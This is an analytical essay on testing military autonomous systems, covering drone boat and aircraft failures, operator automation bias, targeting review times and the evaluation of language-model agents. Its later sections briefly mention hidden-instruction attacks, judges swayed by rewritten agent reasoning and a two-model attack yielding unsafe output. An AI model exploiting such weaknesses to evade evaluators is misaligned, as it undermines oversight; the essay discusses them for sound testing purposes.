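In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters, which obtained videos, identified the builders as the rival companies Saronic and BlackSea. According to The Maritime Executive (2025), the moving boat hit a wave and rose out of the water just before the impact. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing the support boat's captain into the sea. The captain survived and declined medical attention.

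An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. If so, bench tests with the real hardware should have had a good chance of finding the problem. Those tests may have been run without finding it, so the incidents don't show that anyone skipped them. The Navy and both builders declined to comment on the incidents. The Pentagon said its drone tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

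The Wall Street Journal reported a different failure that November. More than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice control software had shut down during a Navy exercise in May, creating a hazard for other vessels, according to Sherwood News's summary. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post hostile to Anduril, quotes the Journal as reporting that the Navy was launching 30 boats and that crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. Four sailors added warnings to a follow-up report, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

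Aircraft also failed in testing. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two Altius drones crashed in November tests, one after falling 8,000 feet. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* also noted that Anduril's Ghost X helicopter drone had fallen during army training in Germany in January. An "AI failure" like this can have an ordinary mechanical cause. Anduril blamed a faulty rotor and said it had fixed the problem, but an army officer said the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold (DroneXL, 2025).

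Anduril argued in its defence that trials are supposed to produce failures. "We do fail… a lot," the company wrote, and described a cycle of testing, failing and refining. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, suggested to Semafor that established competitors were trying to undermine the company.

Anduril is right that a crash on a test range is not a scandal by itself. Two crashes in 20 flights would be alarming, but two in 500 might be a decent record for a new aircraft. The "hundreds of tests" cover all of Anduril's products, so we can't tell which rate is closer. The public evidence is too limited to conclude that its weapons are unusually unreliable.

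There is more reason to worry about the Navy's boats, because the evidence suggests that the Navy committed to buying them before trials exposed real faults. Testing did influence the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. The July event was also supposed to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, and organisers of a showcase want it to succeed, which can conflict with a tester's need to find faults. The Navy could argue that it can install better software on boats it has already bought. That makes buying the hulls early a reasonable gamble, but the fleet isn't ready until the new software passes its own trials.

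### When many machines act together

The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command. The machines in a swarm coordinate with one another, so the group can fail even when each machine works properly. Two drones might each turn to avoid a collision and end up in each other's path. Fifty might pursue the same decoy because the first one reported it as a launcher. The Pentagon's manual calls such unexpected patterns emergent behaviour and requires testers to look for them.

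A successful test with ten drones may reveal little about how a hundred will perform. Ten drones have 45 possible pairs that could collide or miscommunicate, and a hundred have 4,950. If every drone sends a message to every other, one round of messages rises from 90 to 9,900. The radio network may work well in the small trial but become overloaded in the large one, leaving the drones to act on old information. Testers should therefore enlarge the swarm in steps, then jam some links, remove some drones and make one of them report false targets.

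Larger swarms are also more likely to have at least one failure. If each drone has an independent 1% chance of failing on a mission, a swarm of 100 has a 63% chance of losing at least one. A well-designed swarm can tolerate such losses. Shared faults are more dangerous because every machine runs the same software, so many can fail at once. If 30 boats each had an independent 5% chance of shutting down, the chance of losing more than a dozen at once would be less than one in a billion. The May shutdown, which left more than a dozen boats idle, almost certainly had a common cause.

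For the same reason, a flight by 100 identical drones is closer to one trial than to 100. Repeating such a test is expensive. Reuters puts the price of American autonomous boats at up to a few million dollars each, so a single exercise with 30 could put tens of millions at risk. Testers can fly ten real drones alongside 90 simulated ones, and the guidebook recommends simulation for studying swarms. But they still need some live flights with large swarms to check the simulation.

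## Operators: measuring how they use the system, and training them

A drone that passes every trial on the range can still kill the passengers of a bus if its software wrongly identifies the bus as a target and its operator approves the strike. Whenever an army relies on operators to catch a machine's errors, testers have to measure how many they catch when using the real software at the pace of a real operation.

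### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead an operator to approve a lorry as a target because the drone has labelled it a launcher, or to miss a launcher in plain view because the drone has not labelled it. Psychologists call the opposite problem algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say they think algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is right, gets too little attention. This is partly because people blame others less for harm that comes from ignoring advice than for harm that comes from acting on it. They give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had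 correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress. An army that warns its operators only about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, may end up with crews who ignore correct warnings.

### A trial that counts both kinds of mistake

Suppose the army tests 24 ordinary operators of the launcher drone. Each judges 100 flags with two minutes for each flag, and another 100 with only 20 seconds. In both sets, 80 flags show real launchers and 20 are false alarms that the software raised in earlier tests. Testers know the right answers because they parked the vehicles themselves. Half the operators start with the hurried set, so that practice and tiredness affect both sets equally. These are invented results:

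| | Two minutes per flag | 20 seconds per flag |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms approved, out of 480 | 48 (10%) | 168 (35%) |
| Real launchers rejected, out of 1,920 | 192 (10%) | 288 (15%) |
| Share of all approvals that were wrong | 2.7% | 9.3% |

Testers need both error rates, because an operator who approved everything would never reject a real launcher. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates how well people distinguish real targets from false ones and how ready they are to say yes. The measure of how well they distinguish them is

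*d*′ = *z*(share of real launchers approved) − *z*(share of false alarms approved),

where *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses scores 0. With two minutes, the operators score 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. With 20 seconds, they score 1.04 + 0.39 = 1.42.

Suppose another group, also with two minutes per flag, approves 95% of the real launchers and 20% of the false alarms. Its score is 2.49, so these operators distinguish launchers from lorries almost as well but approve more readily. The army could probably correct that with clearer rules and some practice. A fall from 2.56 to 1.42 is harder to correct with training, because hurried operators are no longer using the evidence that distinguishes launchers from lorries. They may need more time, a better picture or a second source.

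Operators who see one false alarm in every five flags will stay suspicious. If the software is wrong only once in 100 flags in service, they may stop checking the flags. Testers should therefore vary the share of false alarms without telling the operators what it is, although this makes the trial expensive. At one in 100, collecting the 480 false alarms in each column of the table would take 48,000 flags. The trial should also include launchers that the software missed and a comparison group that works without the software. The 4,800 judgements come from only 24 people, so they provide less evidence than 4,800 independent trials would, just as repeated passes over one launcher provide less evidence than passes over different launchers.

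### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a simpler version of such a trial in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after participants answered, an AI or a human analyst gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

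How people responded to the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated that people at the bottom changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those at the top 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

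If the curve is right, a short introductory course might increase automation bias, because it would move complete beginners towards the middle. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the high-knowledge end of the curve rests on few people. Changing an answer is also sensible when the advice is right. A more useful result is that, among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background were right only about half the time when they changed an answer on the AI's advice, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

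In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. Looking only at trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, task skill and background in AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

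The assurance case for the launcher drone assumed that operators would approve no more than one in ten false alarms. The cadets' rate is just within that limit, but the margin of error is 4.4% to 12.1%, so even this better group might exceed the limit. The experiment may also understate the danger in real targeting work, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a user of Maven may see the software's label first.

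Cadets and civilians appeared about equally likely to reject correct AI advice, at 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, but these figures probably exaggerate distrust greatly. The cadets' percentage is a share of 516 trials, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, right or wrong. About half of those, or 258, should have contained correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections, almost nine in ten of the trials with correct advice, yet the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help. The count therefore seems to include many cases in which cadets already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is much better evidence about excessive trust than about excessive distrust.

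The cadets also paid attention to testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested. The matched civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is encouraging if the army gives its operators honest test results, but if it oversells a system, trained operators may be the first to trust it too much.

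There is less evidence about time pressure in military tasks, but medical and laboratory studies point in the same direction. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants in a pathology task relied on AI advice more when they had to hurry. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Experienced professionals relied on it less. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that people under time pressure became worse at accepting good advice and at resisting bad advice, and less accurate overall. The effects in both studies were modest, but participants already had the material they needed. An analyst reviewing a target may have to request another image or call another headquarters, and hurrying can shorten those steps only so far.

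### Minutes for each target

If 20 reviewers are at their desks at every hour of the day, they have a combined 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes a day for review. The figure of 20 is the size of the 18th Airborne Corps's Maven targeting cell.

| Pace | Time for each target | Reviewers on duty if each target needs 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 29 minutes | 21 |
| 5,000 targets a day | 6 minutes | 105 |
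| 1,000 targets an hour | 72 seconds | 500 |

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If the unit has only 20 people in total and each works 12 hours a day, the review times in the table halve. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 200 of the day's 1,000 arrive in a single hour, 20 reviewers on duty have six minutes for each unless some targets wait.

These paces come from public claims about American targeting. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kane and Chaudhry also report that Project Maven has claimed 5,000 targets in a single day, and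 that intelligence officials have publicly stated a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour.

US targeting doctrine requires staff to identify a target positively, weigh the likely civilian harm against military necessity and complete a legal review before a commander approves a strike. A team of 20 could do serious work on these steps in 29 minutes per target, but very little in 72 seconds. The figures don't prove that anyone rushed the reviews in Iran. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the number of reviewers, and staff may have examined many of the targets before the war. Listing a target is also not the same as striking it. Central Command carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 342 a day, which would give the same 20 reviewers 84 minutes for each strike.

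Pressure on reviewers will probably grow. According to Bloomberg News, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says AI will "increase the tempo of operations". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

The best-known allegation of rushed review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that draws on large databases to flag suspected militants. Kane and Chaudhry recount a 2024 report by +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, that Lavender had flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza. According to the magazine, officers estimated that the system was wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

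The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The remedy depends on which account is right, and the public evidence is not enough to determine that. Reviewers needed more time if they had only 20 seconds, but better-trained reviewers would have changed little if commanders accepted a high risk of error.

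A staff shortage would not explain a 20-second review. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day could have spent five minutes on each of 37,000 people and finished in less than three weeks.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army sent Patriot air-defence batteries to the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly to stop ballistic missiles. In late March, one battery's software misclassified a British Tornado bomber as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. In early April, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 fighter as a ballistic missile, and Patriots shot it down, killing the pilot.

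Several safeguards failed together. Horowitz and Kahn describe problems in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friends from enemies, and say that an established practice of leaving Patriot on its automatic settings made them worse. The crews could in principle have intervened, but they had little time and little reason to think the display was wrong.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This design makes sense under heavy missile attack, when a person could not keep up. In Iraq, however, there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still raise four false alarms over 40,000 flights, perhaps as many as there were real missiles near a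 given battery. Kane and Chaudhry stress another of the board's findings, that crews had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions stopped holding. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for many years, explained in *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017) why training had not produced competent supervisors. Automation had taken over the routine work and left crews to supervise the system. The Army treated this as an easier job, but it is harder in one important respect, because a supervisor has to know the system and the air battle well enough to recognise the rare moment when the machine is wrong. Crews mostly practised fixed drills, which taught them to carry out the normal sequence quickly. People are also bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening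 within seconds. The Army often moved soldiers to other posts before they had developed expertise.

Hawley's account makes it hard to blame the operators. They did roughly what the Army had taught them, with equipment that left them little room to do anything else. His account also implies that more of the same drills would have helped little.

### A training standard

Training for the launcher drone should start with its actual test results. Operators need to know that it finds 95% of launchers on farmland by day but only 46% at night, and they should see dozens of its real mistakes. They can't learn when to expect errors from a general warning that "AI can be wrong." After the course, testers could check whether operators understand the system's limits by showing them a new scene and asking them to predict whether the drone will get it right.

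Crews then need to practice with planted faults, because a good system rarely produces real ones. If the drone raises one false alarm in 200 flags and an operator reviews 50 flags a shift, the operator will see a false alarm about every four shifts. Improving the software can also make its users less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

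*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that an organization deliberately make its AI give wrong answers, watch how staff react and then correct the problems it finds. In the paper's hypothetical military case, an AI that alerts command staff to threats makes a wide variety of errors during the drill. Leaders use the results to judge whether the danger of over-reliance outweighs the time the AI saves. If many operators miss the same kind of error, leaders might introduce a checklist. The proposal is sensible, but it isn't evidence that such drills work. An army would also have to ensure that a false target planted for a drill could never reach a live weapon.

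Operators should practise refusing a target while a commander is pressing them to approve it, and calling off an attack that has already begun. Instructors should time these drills. The launcher drone must break off within two seconds of an abort command, but if the operator takes six seconds to notice the mistake and press the button, a drone flying at 40 metres a second can cover 320 metres before it turns away. Instructors should never mark an operator down for a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong, or trainees will learn to approve whatever they are shown.

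A certification test needs enough planted errors to tell strong operators from weak ones. Suppose the pass mark is 90%. With ten planted errors, an operator who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a 38% chance of passing. With 50 planted errors, that chance falls to about 5%, while an operator who catches 95% still passes 96% of the time. The test also needs real launchers, because otherwise an operator could pass by rejecting everything.

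Each software update can make this knowledge out of date. If a new version finds launchers in woodland that the old one missed, but starts to mistake farm tanks for launchers, experienced operators will be looking for the wrong errors. Retraining them takes time, which advocates of rapid updates tend to leave out. If 2,000 operators spend half a day on each monthly update, the army loses 12,000 working days a year, roughly the work of 50 people. It could lose fewer by giving operators a one-page list of newly discovered failures and a short test after minor changes, and saving the full course for updates that change how the system fails.

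Commanders need a different course because they decide where a unit uses the system, how fast it works and how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose a targeting tool lists 1,000 names at a high confidence cutoff, 50 of them wrong, and 3,000 at a lower cutoff, 450 of them wrong. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 15%, but the commander should look at the error rate among the 2,000 extra names, which is 20%. Commanders should also practise slowing an operation down when reviewers fall behind. Kahn and colleagues argue that if official procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the organization's leaders are at fault, not a biased operator.

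### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets fairly strong training requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Each armed service must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics well enough to exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The services must also review training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, three senior officials must verify that adequate training is available and that operators and commanders use it. They must also verify that the training, the controls and the weapon together "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement.

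A trial like the one with 24 operators would be a good way to demonstrate this. But the directive sets no pass mark and no maximum rate of wrong approvals, and it does not specifically order retraining after an update. It also probably doesn't cover analysts who use Maven at a headquarters. A revised directive was due by 3 September 2026, but none appears to be public.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 covers more people in less detail. The White House ordered the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum" within 120 days, a deadline that fell on 3 October 2026. Staff are to learn to use AI in line with official guidance and to keep up with what the latest systems can and can't do. This general training is useful, but it doesn't replace training on a particular system. The memorandum does not require anyone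 to publish the curriculum or announce its completion, so outsiders may not learn whether the agencies met the deadline.

Pete Hegseth has since set a better test of success for defences against drones. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on speeding up these defences, he declared that buying, testing or delivering a system does not count as a success unless operators have the right training and can use it lawfully and safely, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay. Commanders can follow both instructions only if someone measures whether operators are ready. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon does not have enough operators who can catch a fluent language model inventing facts.

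### Whether training works, and when something else works better

The evidence that training reduces automation bias is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as comparable civilians, but they differed from the civilians in ways that may have nothing to do with training. They had chosen a military career, they were better at the task from the start, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The pathology study links professional experience with less reliance on AI, but experience takes years to acquire and a course may not provide it. The intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues trained improved between tests, but they were judging images without advice from an AI.

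No public study seems to have measured automation bias in military crews before and after training. An army could run one fairly cheaply. Suppose it wants to know whether a course halves the rate at which operators approve false alarms, from 18% to 9%. It could randomly assign operators to take the course before or after the test, and show each of them ten false alarms among many correct flags. About 60 operators per group would give it a good chance of detecting such an effect, even if each person's answers are somewhat correlated.

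When the screen encourages a mistake, changing the software may help more than a training course. The drone's software could require the operator to identify the vehicle before it displays its own label, so that agreement between the two would be some evidence that the label is right. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs push users to check the machine's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Patriot needed this kind of change because its crews had no good way to find out that the display was wrong.

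When a check takes longer than the time available, the only remedy is more time. If it takes four minutes to get a picture from a second sensor, a reviewer with 72 seconds can't use one, however well trained. The army must then add reviewers or approve fewer targets. It can also spend more of the review time on targets near civilians. At 5,000 targets a day, 20 reviewers could spend three minutes on each of 4,000 isolated military vehicles and still have almost 17 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets near civilians. This works only if the army knows where the civilians are, and an out-of-date database could put a school among the targets that get three minutes.

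Slowing down can also let a target escape. A mobile launcher may drive away within ten minutes and fire from somewhere else, which is a good reason to keep some reviewers free for urgent targets. Reviewers don't need to hurry as much over a warehouse or a headquarters building, which will still be there in an hour.

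## Language models and agents: testing systems that keep changing

The operator of the launcher drone judges one kind of answer, and testers can mark each judgement right or wrong because they know where they parked the vehicles. But a staff officer might ask a language model to summarise 40 intelligence reports in the morning and draft a supply plan in the afternoon. Each task needs its own test questions and standard of success, and staff keep finding new tasks. By the end of August 2026, more than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

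### Why a good score tells testers less

Testers can't check a supply plan against a single correct answer, because many different plans would work. One plan may be quick but leave a depot unguarded, and two experienced officers may disagree about whether that is acceptable. Software engineers call this lack of a dependable standard for judging outputs the test oracle problem.

Language models also make mistakes in fluent prose. A model may describe a bridge that doesn't exist as confidently as a real one, and even give a grid reference. Graders therefore have to check each fact against a source, which takes much longer than checking a box that an image-recognition system has drawn around a vehicle.

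A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each next word partly at random. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which repeated runs differed even at settings that users expect to give identical results. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions once each and gets 80 right answers. The model may answer the same 80 correctly every time, so staff can learn which questions to avoid. Or it may answer any of the 100 correctly four times in five, so it can get a question right one day and wrong the next. Testers can tell these cases apart only by asking each question several times.

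Suppliers replace their models every few months, and a new model can score higher overall yet make errors the old one didn't. If the old model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 930, the new model may have corrected 70 errors and introduced 40. Testers should list those 40 questions, because staff who have learned to trust the old model on them are now worse off.

Pentagon rules give programme offices limited help with such changes. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical targeting programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found that the core guidance was weak or missing on what should trigger retraining, how to trace a model's versions and how to manage declining performance. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps. They studied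 written rules rather than real programmes, so some offices may do better than the rules require.

### What a tester can do in 30 days

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered an arrangement with AI companies that would let the Pentagon deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, but he named no test that a model must pass before deployment. The Pentagon's operational testing manual doesn't supply one either, because it excludes generative AI.

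Suppose a test team already has 2,000 military questions and asks a new model each one ten times. A computer can collect the 20,000 answers in about a day. If an expert needs five minutes to mark each answer, the marking takes 1,667 hours. That is about 21 working days for ten experts, or nearly the whole period.

The team could instead have another language model mark the answers. That would take only hours, but Richard and colleagues report serious weaknesses in such automated judges. The judges' verdicts can change when someone rewords the marking instructions without changing their meaning. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues think these judges are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification. As a sensible compromise, experts could mark every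 answer to the 300 most dangerous questions, which would take ten of them about three days, and check a random sample of the rest.

Other kinds of testing fit less well. The durations here are illustrative and assume a well-staffed team:

| Work | Time needed | Possible within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun an existing set of questions | Days to weeks, depending on marking | Yes |
| Try known attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document | One to two weeks | Yes, though new attacks may escape |
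| Write and check questions for a new use | One to three months | Only a small set |
| Measure whether staff catch the model's errors | Several weeks, plus time to recruit them | Only if staff are standing by |
| Observe an agent through a real 90-day planning cycle | 90 days | No |

If the tests already exist, thirty days can therefore be enough to find out whether a new model is worse than the old one at a familiar job, but it is rarely enough to approve a model for a new job with serious consequences. The rule is reasonable for routine drafting, where a delay may leave staff with an older model that makes more mistakes, but it is much harder to defend for targeting.

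The number of suppliers also adds to the testing workload. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would have to start 32 assessments a year. At 30 days each, these would occupy nearly three teams working every day of the year.

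In practice, the Pentagon has sometimes taken longer than the 30-day aim. On 16 June 2026, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the platform in early July. It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing. Connecting a new supplier's product may take longer than updating a model already on the platform, so this delay doesn't prove that the aim is unattainable.

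Kane and Chaudhry point out that security accreditation examines whether software endangers the network, while capability evaluation examines whether it does what the supplier claims. A military could therefore complete a long security review without learning how often a model makes things up. Kane and Chaudhry write that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and that no Pentagon decision-maker surveyed in mid-2026 reported a time under six months.

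### Why 20 reliable steps can make an unreliable task

An agent may search a database, extract positions from reports, check fuel stocks and then write a plan, with each step building on the one before. Suppose the task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the agent gets all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one run in five contains an error.

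| Reliability of each step | Error-free runs, 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Steps are seldom independent. Testers who examine a step in isolation usually give it clean input, but in a real run it receives whatever the previous step produced. If messier input lowers the reliability of each step from 99% to 98%, the share of 20-step runs without an error drops from 82% to 67%. Errors can also come to seem more certain as agents pass them on. One agent might report a "possible launcher", the next might drop the word "possible", and a third might describe the launcher as confirmed because two agents have mentioned it.

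Dependence between steps can also make error-free runs more common. Suppose that in 95% of runs the data are sound and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, while in the other 5% an enemy has corrupted the data and each step succeeds about 82% of the time. The average over all steps is still 99%, yet about 93% of runs finish without an error. But the agent fails in almost every run with corrupted data, and those may be the runs in which a commander needs it most. Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, so more runs end in a good result. The estimate that 82% of runs succeed is therefore a warning about long tasks, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

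Testers should therefore run whole tasks. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs succeed, they need 59 complete 20-step runs without a failure, or 1,180 steps in total. Testing steps one at a time would take 1,169 successful trials for the same claim. That is almost as much work, and the result holds only if the steps fail independently. Testing whole runs avoids that assumption and requires only that one run doesn't affect another.

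### Eight assumptions behind military tests

To identify the assumptions behind established test methods, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices, such as a particular metric or test procedure. From these practices, they identified eight assumptions about the system under test. They argue that agents weaken all eight in command and control, the work of directing forces.

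| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It combines its tools into new actions |
| | They know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| | The connected systems stay the same | It may gain tools or other agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Small early differences alter every later step |
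| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| | The objective stays fixed | It may reorder its own priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and can stop it in time | It works quickly and keeps changing, so the person falls behind |

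Specifiability means testers can describe a system well enough in advance to choose good tests. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that makes two proposals. One is to move a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other is to move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

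Stability problems can be invisible from outside. If a planning agent suddenly puts a different objective first, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the commander sees the same new list of priorities in both cases.

In their example of composability, three agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is valid by itself, but the three are based on different positions and timetables. Human staff might have noticed the mismatch while talking to one another, but the agents have replaced those conversations. A system may also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although attacking either model alone worked less than 3% of the time.

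Armies already rely on human staffs, who also have memories, change their priorities and write different plans from the same orders. This is a good reason not to demand proof that an agent will never fail. But the comparison is only partly right, because armies have centuries of experience with the mistakes officers make, and an officer's misunderstanding usually stays in one headquarters. Every headquarters that uses the same model may make the same mistake on the same day.

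### Smaller claims that tests might support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods can't support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably. The weak part of an assurance case would be the argument that test results still apply in the field. They propose ten narrower claims, which testers might be able to support as methods improve.

For specifiability, testers would claim that the agent is fit for a named role under stated conditions, that they can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine, and that a separate program blocks certain dangerous actions. The last claim is the most convincing. Like the drone's safety monitor, the blocking program is fairly easy to test but works only for dangers that a rule can describe.

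For stability, they would claim they can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation between runs, trace the change to its cause, and get a correction to every part of the system that depends on the faulty information.

Four more claims concern groups of agents. To support them, testers would measure how much the group's behaviour differs from what they predicted by testing its members individually. They would also observe the messages between agents, plant known errors to see how far they spread, and look for behaviour that appears only in the group. The last claim seems the hardest to support, because nobody can list in advance all the behaviour that might appear.

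Richard and colleagues make no claims about supervisability because they did not assess whether people can supervise agents effectively. That would require trials with human operators, like those for the launcher drone. But testers judge whether operators trust an agent too much by comparing that trust with the agent's performance, which would keep changing if the agent did.

### A ship's picture from one watch to the next

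In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the vessels and aircraft around a naval task group. It chooses which radars, aircraft and sonars to query, and it keeps its memory when the watch changes. They point out that the incoming officer inherits the agent's inferences mixed in with real observations.

Suppose that at 02:00 a radar detects a small vessel on a common fishing route, and the agent labels it a fishing boat. At 04:00 a new officer takes over and sees only the label. The agent treats the label as final and requests no further observations, so nobody notices when the vessel turns towards the task group at 05:00. Every component may have passed its tests, and because the software hasn't changed, the usual rules wouldn't prompt a retest.

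Testers could look for this weakness by replaying the same sensor data 20 times with an empty memory and 20 times with the previous watch's memory. Suppose the agent requests a second look at the vessel in 19 of the runs with an empty memory but only 11 of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 tests. The testers could then remove one remembered item at a time to find the one responsible.

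The navy could require the software to mark a vessel's label "unconfirmed" and request a new observation if the task group has not observed the vessel within 20 nautical miles for 30 minutes. Testers should also check that an officer's correction to a label reaches every summary and every other ship within, say, one minute. Wiping the memory at each handover would be simpler, but it would make the agent much less useful.

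After these tests, the navy could claim that the agent rechecks nearby vessels on time in the traffic and over the length of watch tested, but not that the whole picture is reliable. During a replay, the agent may also query an aircraft that nobody queried on the original night. The recording then contains no answer, so the testers need a realistic simulator to supply one.

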